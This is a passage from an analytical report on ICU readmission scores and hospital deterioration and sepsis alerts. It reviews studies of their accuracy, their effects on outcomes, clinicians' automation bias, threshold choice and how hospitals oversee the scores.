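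The size of such a trial depends on which patients it counts. Among all discharges, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 7% to 5.6% requires about 9,400 patients. This ICU would need more than nine years to enroll that many, and the trial would have to be larger still if it randomized whole groups of caregivers. But the score can do little for patients it doesn't flag. A trial that randomized only flagged patients, and showed doctors the flag for half of them, would need about 650 patients to detect a fall from 20% to 12%. One ICU could enroll them in almost four years, and four ICUs in about one. The drawback of this design is some contamination, because a doctor who has seen flags on several patients with high urea may start to worry about the next one without a flag, which would make the measured benefit too small.

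The ethical objection to hiding a flag from a doctor assumes that the flag helps patients. Until someone has shown that it does, patients whose flags are visible may be worse off, since they may spend an unnecessary night in intensive care. The objection is weaker still when staff are scarce. If a follow-up nurse can visit only half of the flagged patients, choosing them by lot is at least as fair as visiting whoever is nearest, and it provides the comparison with almost no extra work.

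## What happened when readmission scores were brought into discharge decisions

Few hospitals have published what happened once their doctors could see a readmission score. The clearest figures on what happened to patients come from SWIFT, the five-item points score from 2008, rather than from a neural network or boosted trees.

### SWIFT on daily rounds

Doctors at an American academic hospital added SWIFT to the daily rounds of their medical ICU and published the results in 2014. The team had each patient's score and the corresponding percentage risk of readmission when it discussed a discharge. The study covered 5,293 consecutive patients who left the unit alive, and compared 1,906 from before the change with 1,938 from after it.

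Readmissions did not fall after the scores were brought into discharge decisions. The 24-hour readmission rate was 1.9% before and 2.4% after, and the seven-day rate was 6.5% before and 7.4% after. Neither difference was statistically significant, with or without adjustment for severity of illness, which differed between the two groups.

The most likely explanation is that the teams seldom used the SWIFT score. About 508 patients (26.2%) scored above 15, the cut-off for high risk, but the teams discussed the score for only a quarter of them, or about 127. Doctors changed the discharge plan in 108 cases, which was 30% of the cases in which they discussed the score. They must therefore have discussed it in about 360 cases, mostly for patients at or below the cut-off. The study's conclusion that doctors modified their decisions in one-third of subjects applies only to those 360 cases. Doctors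 changed the plan for 5.6% of all 1,938 patients.

So few changes could hardly have affected the readmission rate. Even if all 108 patients had a 20% risk and each change cut it by 40%, as the extra day did in the earlier example, the changes would have prevented about nine readmissions out of roughly 140, lowering the seven-day rate by less than half a percentage point. By a rough calculation, a comparison of this size could reliably detect only a much larger fall, from 6.5% to about 4.4% or lower. The 95% confidence interval for the actual change runs from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 2.5. A large benefit from SWIFT, as this unit used it, is therefore very unlikely, but a small benefit or some harm is still possible.

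Doctors responded to SWIFT scores above 15 by more often prolonging the ICU stay or choosing a ward with monitoring. It is unknown whether these decisions were better. SWIFT ranks patients only moderately well, so many of those who stayed longer would have been fine without the extra time. The teams chose when to discuss the score. If they did so mainly when they were already in doubt, making the discussion compulsory would change fewer than 30% of decisions. The study compared two successive periods, so other changes, such as more free ICU beds, may have affected the readmission rate.

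### Clinicians' estimates against a model's

A readmission score is of little use if staff already know which patients will return. *Man vs. machine* (2019), a conference abstract from the University of Chicago, tested how well staff in a medical ICU could predict this. Nurses and doctors of all grades gave 2,832 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, of how likely patients were to return after 937 discharges. Of these patients, 114 (12%) returned during the same hospital stay. The median rating had an AUROC of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.75), while a machine-learning model of unspecified type reached 0.78 (0.74 to 0.83). Combining the two gave 0.79, so the ratings added almost nothing to the model's ranking.

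The comparison was somewhat unfair to the clinicians. They could answer up to 36 hours before the patient left, while the model used everything on record at discharge. Half of the clinicians' scores lay between 2 and 4, so many patients must have tied, and the AUROC counts a tie as half right. More importantly, doctors had already delayed discharge for the patients who worried them most, so the study measured their judgement only on the remaining patients. Still, those are the patients for whom a discharge score would be used, and the result suggests that it could give doctors information they don't already have.

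Wu, Shirley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU*, compared a model with doctors' discharge decisions at the Cleveland Clinic. They trained four kinds of model on 17,852 medical ICU admissions from 2015 to 2019 to predict every hour whether a patient could leave without returning or dying within 72 hours. Boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.91 and a neural network 0.80. On 509 admissions from April and May 2020, the gap nearly disappeared (0.85 against 0.84). These figures aren't comparable with those of readmission scores, because much of the task is distinguishing patients on a ventilator or dialysis from patients who are almost ready to leave.

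The team compared only the boosted trees with the doctors, using the decisions made at 8:30 each morning in 2020. The table counts patient-days.

| | Doctors kept the patient | Doctors discharged the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted "not ready" | 1,590 | 120 |
| Model predicted "ready" | 187 | 89 |

The model's predictions matched the doctors' decisions on 84.5% of patient-days, which Wu and colleagues present as close agreement. Always predicting "not ready" would have matched the doctors' decisions on 89.5%, because most ICU patients are not discharged on any given morning. The model predicted "ready" for 89 of the 209 discharges.

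In the paper's abstract, the other 120 patients had 2.32 times the risk of readmission or death within 72 hours, compared with the 89 whom both the doctors and the model considered ready (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.9). The paper gives the ratio as 2.23 in its results and as seven in its discussion, but only 2.32 fits the interval. The interval is also consistent with about 25 events among the 120 patients and 8 among the 89, or 21% against 9%. These counts are estimates, and they total slightly more than the 30 events the paper lists for the whole group.

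### Why the Cleveland ratio doesn't show a benefit

The ratio shows that the model can identify higher-risk patients among those whom doctors discharge. It isn't evidence that those patients would have done better by staying, because nobody observed what happens to such patients when they stay, and some of them are sick enough to deteriorate wherever they are.

Counting readmissions makes this harder to see. A patient who gets worse during an extra day in the ICU can't be readmitted that day, so the deterioration isn't counted, even if the patient gained nothing from staying. A fair comparison would follow both groups from the morning of the decision and count deaths, days on organ support and days in hospital, wherever they occurred.

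If 25 of the 120 patients had an event, following the model would also have kept the other 95 in intensive care longer, although they had no event within 72 hours of leaving. Doctors may have moved some of the 120 out of intensive care to free beds for sicker patients, and the comparison does not count those patients' outcomes in the doctors' favor.

Earlier discharge based on the model is also untested. The model classed patients as ready a median of five hours before the doctors did, or nine hours at a lower threshold, but no patients left at the earlier time. Their good outcomes followed extra hours of care that they would have missed if they had been discharged when the model classed them as ready.

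Wu and colleagues checked the charts for the 307 patient-days on which the doctors disagreed with the model. On 178 of them the patient left later the same day, and on 25 the patient was ready but had no bed to go to, so an earlier prediction would often have gained a few hours at most. On 61 days the patient had a clinical reason to stay, such as a planned endoscopy, a new fever or delirium. The team attributed another 25 to errors in the data about patients on dialysis, high-flow oxygen or drugs to support blood pressure. A doctor at the bedside would see that a patient was on dialysis. The paper describes all 307 as days when the model favoured discharge and the doctors did not, but its table has only 187 such days.

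### The on-off study of Pacmed Critical

Two Dutch university hospitals, Amsterdam UMC and Leiden University Medical Center, planned to show doctors the score. They used Pacmed Critical, the boosted-tree product, and intended to include 1,500 patients between March 2022 and June 2023. Patients qualified once the treating team considered them fit to leave the ICU, meaning they no longer needed a ventilator or other ICU-only treatment. The study excluded patients with COVID-19, those in palliative care or with an agreement not to return to intensive care, and those transferred directly to other hospitals.

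Doctors decided on discharges as usual in "off" periods. In "on" periods, they could also see the score, but only after judging the patient fit for discharge. The intensivist in charge made the final decision in both periods.

The study's main aim was to compare the AUROC and calibration of the model with those of the intensivists' estimates of readmission or death within seven days. Secondary outcomes included the number of decisions that changed after doctors saw the score, readmissions and deaths within seven days, and the length of the ICU and hospital stay.

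An earlier draft protocol from Leiden, included in van der Meijden's master's thesis *Explainable AI for Predicting ICU Readmission* (2021), explains how doctors there were to estimate readmission risk. After the morning round, the team would discuss each patient who was ready to leave, and one of the doctors would enter a risk between 0 and 30%, the main reasons for it and how confident they felt. The software would store its own prediction at the same moment without displaying it. This silent run would also provide a useful record of doctors' estimates made without the model's influence.

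The draft called for 300 to 600 patients. At the 5.3% event rate seen in Amsterdam, that would give 16 to 32 events and a margin of error of about 0.10 to 0.14 on each AUROC, which is too wide to detect a difference like the one in Chicago. The later plan for 1,500 patients would have given about 80 events. Leiden's ultimate goal was a randomized trial.

Even the larger study was poorly suited to measuring benefit. With 750 patients in each kind of period, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the score roughly halved readmissions and deaths. Doctors also saw the score only after deciding on discharge, so they could use it to delay a transfer but not to find patients who could have left earlier and hadn't been considered.

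The periods may also have followed one another instead of alternating. Patrick Thoral, the Amsterdam intensivist who directed the study, said in an October 2022 interview (Amsterdam Economic Board's *AI innovation can save lives in ICU*) that doctors had first given their own predictions and were now using the software. If that was the whole sequence, the study has the same weakness as the SWIFT comparison.

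As of December 2026, no results from the study appear to have been published, and its registration has not changed since August 2022. In the interview, Thoral said the software was already helping doctors. When its prediction differed from their judgment, the team looked at the patient again, and "sometimes we change our opinion". The study was designed to count how often the team changed its opinion, which matters because a change can be for the worse.

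### What doctors would do with a percentage

The same two hospitals had asked their doctors in 2021 what they expected from the tool. Van der Meijden (2025), in *Leveraging AI-based prediction in perioperative and critical care*, reports answers from 64 of the 93 doctors contacted. Of those who answered, 92% thought a discharge tool could be valuable, 91% were willing to consult it before deciding, and 69% thought they had time to do so. They were split on whether the discharge decision was complex, with 36% saying it was and 34% disagreeing. Doctors in Amsterdam, where two intensivists had helped to develop the software, were somewhat more enthusiastic, and experienced intensivists were less enthusiastic than doctors in training.

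The doctors also named the predicted risk at which they would keep a patient in intensive care and the risk at which they would discharge the patient. The table gives the median answers, with interquartile ranges in brackets.

| | Leiden | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Would postpone discharge at or above | 40% (20–50%) | 20% (10–30%) |
| Would accept discharge at or below | 20% (10–33%) | 10% (7.5–20%) |

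These thresholds are far above the risks that a well-calibrated score normally produces. Nobody had told the respondents that the average risk is about 5%. Even in the highest of the five risk groups that Yang and colleagues later found in Leiden, 22.3% of patients returned, so a typical Leiden doctor would not have kept them in intensive care on that figure alone. The developers' analysis used an alert threshold of 6%. If a doctor reads 12% as reassuringly low, the score will make that doctor less careful, and a patient with more than twice the average risk will be discharged. Van der Meijden concludes that training has to cover how to interpret the percentages. Displaying the average risk next to the patient's could also help.

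But low thresholds aren't necessarily the right ones. Whether a 12% risk justifies another night depends on how much that night would reduce the risk and on who else needs the bed. In the survey, 73% of doctors said they took bed availability into account. Several commented that they would accept a high risk of readmission if it freed a bed for a patient such as a liver transplant recipient. One would accept a high risk of readmission but not of death, and a composite score doesn't separate the two. Doctors who override the score for such reasons aren't misusing it, so a hospital would be wrong to count every override as an error.

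The survey recorded intentions before anyone in Leiden had used the tool. Most respondents (83%) accepted that a risk score could influence them, but on the SWIFT rounds the teams did not discuss the score for three-quarters of high-risk patients.

### The shorter stay that the cost model assumed

Pacmed's case to hospitals and insurers also rests on an economic estimate. In 2022, de Vos, Visser and colleagues, in *The Potential Cost-Effectiveness of a Machine Learning Tool*, simulated 1,000 Dutch ICU patients for a year with and without Pacmed Critical. Two of their co-authors have worked for the company. The simulation was a Markov model, which divides the course of care into states (seven in this case) and moves a set share of patients from one state to another at each step. The result is a ratio:

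cost per QALY gained = (cost with the tool − cost without it) / (QALYs with the tool − QALYs without it)

In the simulation, Pacmed Critical cost €18,507 per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), with a 71% chance of staying under a limit of €30,000. A QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poor health counts for less. A positive ratio under the limit is good value only if the tool adds both health and cost, so the simulation does not predict that Pacmed Critical saves money overall.

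The result depended most on shorter ICU stays. De Vos and colleagues took their inputs from the literature, expert opinion and Amsterdam's data, and they called for research on whether the tool shortens stays. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because high scores in SWIFT led doctors to keep patients longer.

In the earlier example of 1,000 discharges, the average stay would get shorter only if some unflagged patients left sooner. Keeping the 175 flagged patients for another day uses 175 bed-days. If this prevents 14 readmissions of six days each, it saves 84 bed-days, so the unit still uses 91 more than before. To break even, 91 of the 825 unflagged patients would have to leave a day sooner. That is possible only if doctors trust a low score enough to act on it and the ward has a bed. A lack of ward beds was the usual obstacle in the Australian study of discharge delays.

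*Early Health Technology Assessment of Artificial Intelligence in the Intensive Care Unit* (Zwerwer, Van Der Pol and colleagues, 2024) applied a general economic model to a published AI system for predicting ICU discharge and obtained a cost per QALY comparable to the published one. This checks the modelling, but neither this simulation nor the published one can show that the tool shortens stays or prevents readmissions, because both need such effects as inputs.

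### Use without outcome figures

Dutch hospitals expanded their use of the tool without published evidence on its effect. In June 2024, ICT&health reported that two health insurers would pay to extend Pacmed Critical from Maasstad and OLVG to the Catharina Hospital and MST, two other members of the Santeon group. The article called the first phase successful but gave no figures for readmissions, deaths or length of stay. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, a 2025 study of three hospitals, reports accuracy but not effects on patients.

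The most specific claim of benefit is a single case. In a 2026 presentation, *Lessons of 12 years of AI in Dutch Health Care*, Pacmed's co-founder Wouter Kroese described a patient with pancreatitis whom doctors at Amsterdam UMC kept in the ICU for another night because of the software. The patient needed a breathing tube that night. Kroese said that on a ward this would have led to death or a long readmission.

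The case shows how a score could help, and the patient very probably benefited from being in the ICU at that moment. But ward staff might also have noticed the deterioration in time, and one success is not enough to tell how many patients stayed an extra night unnecessarily. At the 6% threshold, there were nearly six false flags for every correct one in the Amsterdam test data.

Kroese writes that Pacmed has shifted its focus from medical decision support to patient throughput and the use of capacity, and lists the indirect business case for better quality among the obstacles to medical AI. A company in that position has less reason to pay for a large trial of discharge decisions. *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility, safety, or effectiveness* (2026) notes that researchers have published hundreds of machine-learning models for decisions in critical care, but that only a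 handful have reached the bedside and even fewer have gone through rigorous trials.

Doctors therefore have some evidence that a model can rank departing patients by readmission risk better than they can, and that a score sometimes changes their decisions, but no good evidence that patients benefit. SWIFT left readmission rates unchanged where teams rarely discussed it, and the published work on Pacmed Critical does not show that readmissions or deaths rose or fell. The published results for the readmission networks from Boston, Seoul and Münster come entirely from stored records, so it is not known whether those networks would influence doctors' decisions.

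## Alerts that direct scarce staff to patients

Researchers have run few trials of readmission scores, so most of the evidence about the effects of acting on predictions comes from hospital alerts for sepsis and general deterioration. Hundreds of hospitals use these alerts, and several teams have compared death rates with and without them.

Like readmission scores, ward alerts rank patients by risk, most of their flags are false, and few staff are free to respond. Some predict an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a death on the ward, which is nearly the composite outcome of the Dutch readmission tool, though over hours instead of a week. But staff usually respond to a ward alert by visiting a patient who may be getting worse at that moment. A readmission score concerns a patient who looks well enough to leave intensive care, and one possible response, keeping that patient another night,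 takes a bed from somebody else. The evidence from alerts therefore applies better to follow-up visits than to delayed discharges.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic's first sepsis model, whose alerts surged in early 2020, was a form of logistic regression. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes, and the team counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), while flagging 18% of patients at random would have missed 82%. About 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case.

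Doctors had already recognized most of the cases that the model caught. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged 6,971 stays in total, or 38 for each chance to speed up treatment.

Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and excluded scores from after the intervention. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could appear to predict a diagnosis a doctor had already made. A readmission score that relies on whether a clinician ordered a lactate test has a similar weakness.

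Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and hospitals can train it further on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had trained it locally. To compare the systems, the team set the threshold in each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

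| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (scale 0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis during the stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Scores above the threshold for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version did better than the original at every site, and its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the team counted only the time before doctors first suspected sepsis. But the sites' thresholds differ so much that Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's, even though each had trained the model on its own patients. The team also excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count, which the model needs. If those cases count as missed, the model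 caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases instead of 60%.

The last row of the table shows the workload that repeated scoring creates. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first would greatly reduce their number, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false. A readmission score calculated once, at discharge, avoids repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new alerts reduced deaths.

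### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) describes a programme at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals, that sends alerts to remote nurses instead of ward staff. Every hour, a logistic regression estimates each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. When the risk reaches 8%, a specially trained remote nurse reviews the chart and contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The doctor can start a rescue protocol, request an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse then checks that staff follow the procedure. The rapid response nurses are on duty day and night and have no patients of their own.

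Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals in stages between August 2016 and January 2019. The team could therefore compare 15,487 stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient reached the threshold but the hospital did not yet have the programme. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for illness, hospital and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Fewer patients went to intensive care. Mortality did not rise among patients who never triggered an alert, so there was no sign that the programme drew attention away from them.

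This is better evidence than the SWIFT comparison, because a trend affecting all the hospitals at once would not coincide with 17 different starting dates. But Kaiser randomised the order of only the first three hospitals and set the order of the rest for practical reasons. The first five hospitals to join supplied two thirds of the stays in the programme group. The team also found no clear change in measurements, treatments or care directives that could explain the lower mortality, and could not rule out a broader change in hospital culture.

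Escobar and colleagues cite two earlier studies with less encouraging results. In a smaller randomized trial by Kollef and colleagues, alerts to a rapid response team shortened hospital stays but did not change ICU admissions or deaths. In a study by Bedoya and colleagues, an automated early warning score also had no effect on ICU admissions or deaths. Nurses on those wards found the alerts excessive and largely ignored the score.

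### Automatic calls to the rapid response team

In July 2026, Nahass, Hanna and colleagues published a study of 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey that removed the human screening step (summarized in an announcement by RWJBarnabas Health, 2026). The hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, another regression model, which updates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. According to Pennic (2026), a score above 60 sends a notification straight to the rapid response team's phones. The system suppresses the notification if the patient already has ICU-level care, receives comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

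Among 23,132 high-risk patients, hospital mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the change. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and ICU transfers did not increase significantly. After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. That would take the death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%, a 14% reduction rather than the 18% reduction in mortality that Pennic reports. The unadjusted odds fell by 24%, so part of the improvement came from differences between the patients in the two periods.

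The extra calls alone can hardly explain the rest of the drop in deaths. For every 100 stays, there were 12 more calls and, after adjustment, about three fewer deaths. For the extra calls to account for this, the team would have had to save more than one in four of the additional patients it saw, in a group where about 23% used to die. Earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway may have helped. RWJBarnabas Health credits a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic calls. A comparison of two periods cannot separate the effects of these from one another or from anything else that changed.

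The model is also unlikely to be the source of a large benefit. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital encounters and found that NEWS, a score that nurses can add up by hand, did better than the Epic index. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning time was one hour for the Epic index and eight hours for NEWS. If the New Jersey programme did save lives, the organized response probably mattered more than the quality of the prediction.

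A change in treatment limits can produce a similar pattern. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) compared two periods at a British hospital and found that mortality among patients with notifications fell from 22.0% to 17.3%. With 669 patients, the drop could be due to chance. The timing of decisions about goals of care also changed. Among patients with a do-not-resuscitate order, the share who already had it before the first notification rose from 35% to 52%.

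A better way to use ordinary records is to compare patients just above an alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be almost equally ill. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) did this at Stanford, where an Epic index of 65 prompted the patient's nurse and doctor to meet and go through a checklist. Escalations in care fell by 10.4 percentage points. This result applies only to patients near the threshold. Escalations also include calls to the rapid response team, and the meeting may replace such a call without making the patient any better.

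Comparing patients by how staff responded gives much weaker evidence. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) followed 2,906 ward patients with an alert. Those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours had cardiac arrests about half as often as the others (1.06% against 2.07%). But a patient whose heart stops before anyone responds to the alert may be counted in the comparison group, which would make responding look protective even if it does nothing. The comparison also rests on only about 46 arrests.

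The best evidence that an alert can save lives comes from a randomized trial summarized in NEJM Journal Watch. Investigators assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to work with or without an early warning system based on nurses' records. Mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. That effect is surprisingly large for a warning and needs to be replicated elsewhere. The trial also shows that hospitals can randomize the display of a risk score, such as one for readmission, on a large scale.

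### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence conflicts with it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. With a readmission score, a clinician could make the first kind of error by keeping a well patient in intensive care because of a false flag, and the second by skipping the usual last check because there is no flag.

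*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized experiment on how a model's predictions affect clinicians' diagnoses. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw the model's predictions with an explanation and 231 without one. Diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model.

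The explanations showed what was wrong but did not undo the harm. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Similarly, doctors in Münster trusted an algorithm more when its curves were hard to understand.

By a rough calculation from these figures, the model would do more harm than good if it were biased for more than about 28% of patients, since 0.72 × 4.4 roughly equals 0.28 × 11.3. The Dutch pooled model badly overestimated risk for Amsterdam's heart surgery patients, who made up about half of the total. The 28% threshold does not carry over to readmission scores, because diagnosis and discharge are different tasks. The comparison still shows how a model that is right on average can make decisions worse.

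Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment exaggerated the problem by building trust and then introducing many errors, but clinicians might also come to trust a readmission score that works well for a year and then becomes less accurate when a laboratory changes a test.

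The effect varies in more recent experiments. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, an October 2026 pilot study with mostly nurse participants, found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The study contrasts this with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice, and relied on it more when it was correct. The dermatologists were judging images in their own field, so they could check the advice themselves.

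A readmission score is harder to check than a reading of a scan. A radiologist can look at the image again, but no examination shows whether a patient's risk is 8% or 16%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is difficult to verify, and that explanations do not reliably help. In one experiment covered by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans correctly 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

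### Choosing a threshold

The right alert threshold depends on what the hospital does with a flag. Suppose a response costs c, prevents a share e of the events it is meant to prevent, and each prevented event is worth V. For a patient with risk p, the expected gain is p × e × V, so the response is worthwhile if p is above

t = c / (e × V).

If preventing an event is worth 50 nurse visits and a visit prevents one event in five, the threshold for a visit is 1 / (0.2 × 50), or 10%. If an extra night in intensive care uses as many resources as five visits and prevents two events in five, the threshold for holding the patient is 5 / (0.4 × 50), or 25%. These values are invented, and nobody has measured e, the fraction of events an action prevents, for a readmission score, but the formula shows why the two actions need different thresholds.

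The Leiden team compared models by net benefit, which applies such a threshold to a whole group of patients. It subtracts t / (1 − t) of a true flag for each false one, which is a ninth at a threshold t of 10%. In the earlier example of 1,000 discharges, the model gives 35 true flags and 140 false ones. Its net benefit is 0.035 − 0.140 / 9 = 0.019, equivalent to 19 true flags per 1,000 discharges with no false ones. Flagging everyone would give 70 true flags and 930 false ones, for a net benefit of 0.070 − 0.930 / 9 = −0.033, while flagging nobody would give zero.

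The next table keeps the same 175 flags and changes only the risk at which a response is worthwhile.

| Response worthwhile above | False flags that cancel one true flag | Net benefit per 1,000, using the score | Net benefit per 1,000, flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32 | 31 | 41 |
| 5% | 19 | 28 | 21 |
| 10% | 9 | 19 | −33 |
| 20% | 4 | 0 | −163 |

The flags are useful only if the minimum risk that justifies a response lies between 4.2%, the risk among unflagged patients, and 20%, the risk among flagged ones. If a 3% risk is enough, the hospital should give the response to everyone, whatever their score. The flags are also worth nothing when the threshold is 20%. A hospital can calculate this range from its own outcomes before it debates the exact threshold.

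### Three visits a day

Net benefit is calculated as if every flag gets a response. Suppose the outreach team of an ICU with 1,000 discharges a year can see three patients a day. Fewer than three patients leave the unit on an average day, so the team could visit each of them once without using a score to choose among them. But it may not have time for everyone if patients need a visit every day for the week in which they might return or die. On average, about 19 recently discharged patients are on the wards, and 3.4 of them are flagged. If flags occur at random, more than three flagged patients will need a visit on about 43% of days, while on others the team will have time to spare.

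Lowering the threshold can now do harm. Suppose a looser setting flags 350 patients a year and catches 49 of the 70 events. If a visit is worthwhile at a 5% risk, the net benefit is 33 per 1,000, compared with 28 for the original setting. But the team can make at most 1,095 visits a year.

| Setting | Flags per year | Visits the team makes | Visits to patients who will return or die |
|---|---|---|---|
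| Original | 175 | 900 | 180 |
| Looser | 350 | 1,080 | 150 |

These rough figures assume that the team picks among flagged patients regardless of their scores. The looser setting keeps the nurses busier, but fewer of their visits go to patients who need them.

Ranking works better than a fixed threshold. Each morning the team could sort all 19 patients by risk and visit the top three, if their risk is high enough to justify it. This would avoid wasting slots on quiet days. However, a patient with a 12% risk might get a visit one week but not the next, depending on who else was on the wards. The hospital therefore needs a response that takes less staff time, such as a phone call to the ward nurse, for high-risk patients who miss the top three.

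Real programmes have solved the problem with more staff. Kaiser's threshold produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients, and 21 hospitals share the cost of the remote nurses. Escobar and colleagues think many hospitals could not match this arrangement. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that a deterioration alert at Duke University Hospital sends one charge nurse 8.7 notifications a day. That is nearly three times what the team in the example could handle.

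### What clinician oversight has to specify

The hospital has to decide who sees the readmission score, when they see it and what they do next, because just asking doctors to oversee the score is too vague to protect patients.

The score should go to somebody with time to act on it. Kaiser's remote nurses spared ward staff the false alerts, whereas the ward nurses in Bedoya's study ignored a score they saw directly. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a neural network whose alerts go first to emergency nurses. The nurses passed about 55% of the alerts on to doctors, and those patients were more likely to get antibiotics in time. Mortality fell after the hospital introduced the alert, though the team calls some of its explanations speculative. An ICU with three discharges a day doesn't need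 a nurse to screen its readmission scores. The doctor in charge can see them on the morning round, before the bed manager assigns a ward bed, and the outreach nurse can see them when the patient leaves.

Doctors should record their own estimate of the risk before they see the score. The hospital then has a judgement that the model has not influenced, and can see whether the doctor changes it afterwards. The neurosurgeons read each scan alone before they saw the prediction, and their accuracy still rose, so doctors who judge first can still benefit from good advice. It is less certain that judging first protects them against bad advice, because the mammography and respiratory failure experiments did not test this.

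A flag needs a stated response, or staff may do nothing. On the SWIFT rounds, teams discussed the score for only a quarter of high-risk patients. Stanford's alert came with a meeting and a checklist, and New Jersey's went to a team whose job was to respond. A readmission score above the lower threshold could lead to daily outreach visits, and one above the higher threshold to a second doctor's review of the discharge. The review should not automatically keep the patient in intensive care, since most flags are false and another patient may need the bed more.

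When a doctor and the score disagree, the record should show both estimates, the decision and a short reason, such as a bed shortage, a treatment limit or an obvious data error. Escobar and colleagues could not identify exactly when and how clinicians acted after an alert, which is one reason they could not explain the lower mortality. Reasons for disagreement can also reveal faults in the model's inputs. At the Cleveland Clinic, 25 of the 307 disagreements reviewed came from data errors. The hospital should also review cases in which doctors followed the score, because a log of overrides alone can't reveal automation bias.

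The doctor responsible for the patient must be able to override the score without asking permission. A named person must also be able to switch it off for everyone the same day. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in 2020 when nurses reported too many. The hospital must also be able to work without the score. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions of Epic's sepsis model silently, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for care. An outreach team that has stopped making its own list of patients it is worried about would have the same problem.

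A low score does not by itself justify moving a patient out of intensive care. In the example, half of the patients who return or die have no flag. Kaiser's model detects 49% of deteriorations at its threshold, and Epic's first sepsis model detected a third of the sepsis cases in Michigan, but neither programme withdrew ordinary care from patients without an alert. Moving a patient out because of a low score would withdraw such care. The score is also least reliable for this purpose, because the model was trained on the outcomes of patients whom doctors had judged ready to leave. If a doctor still considers a patient too ill to leave, a predicted risk of 3% is based on patients who did not have the problem that worries the doctor. If the unit is full, a low score can help staff choose among patients whom a doctor has independently found fit for the ward.

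## What the law asks of the maker and of the hospital

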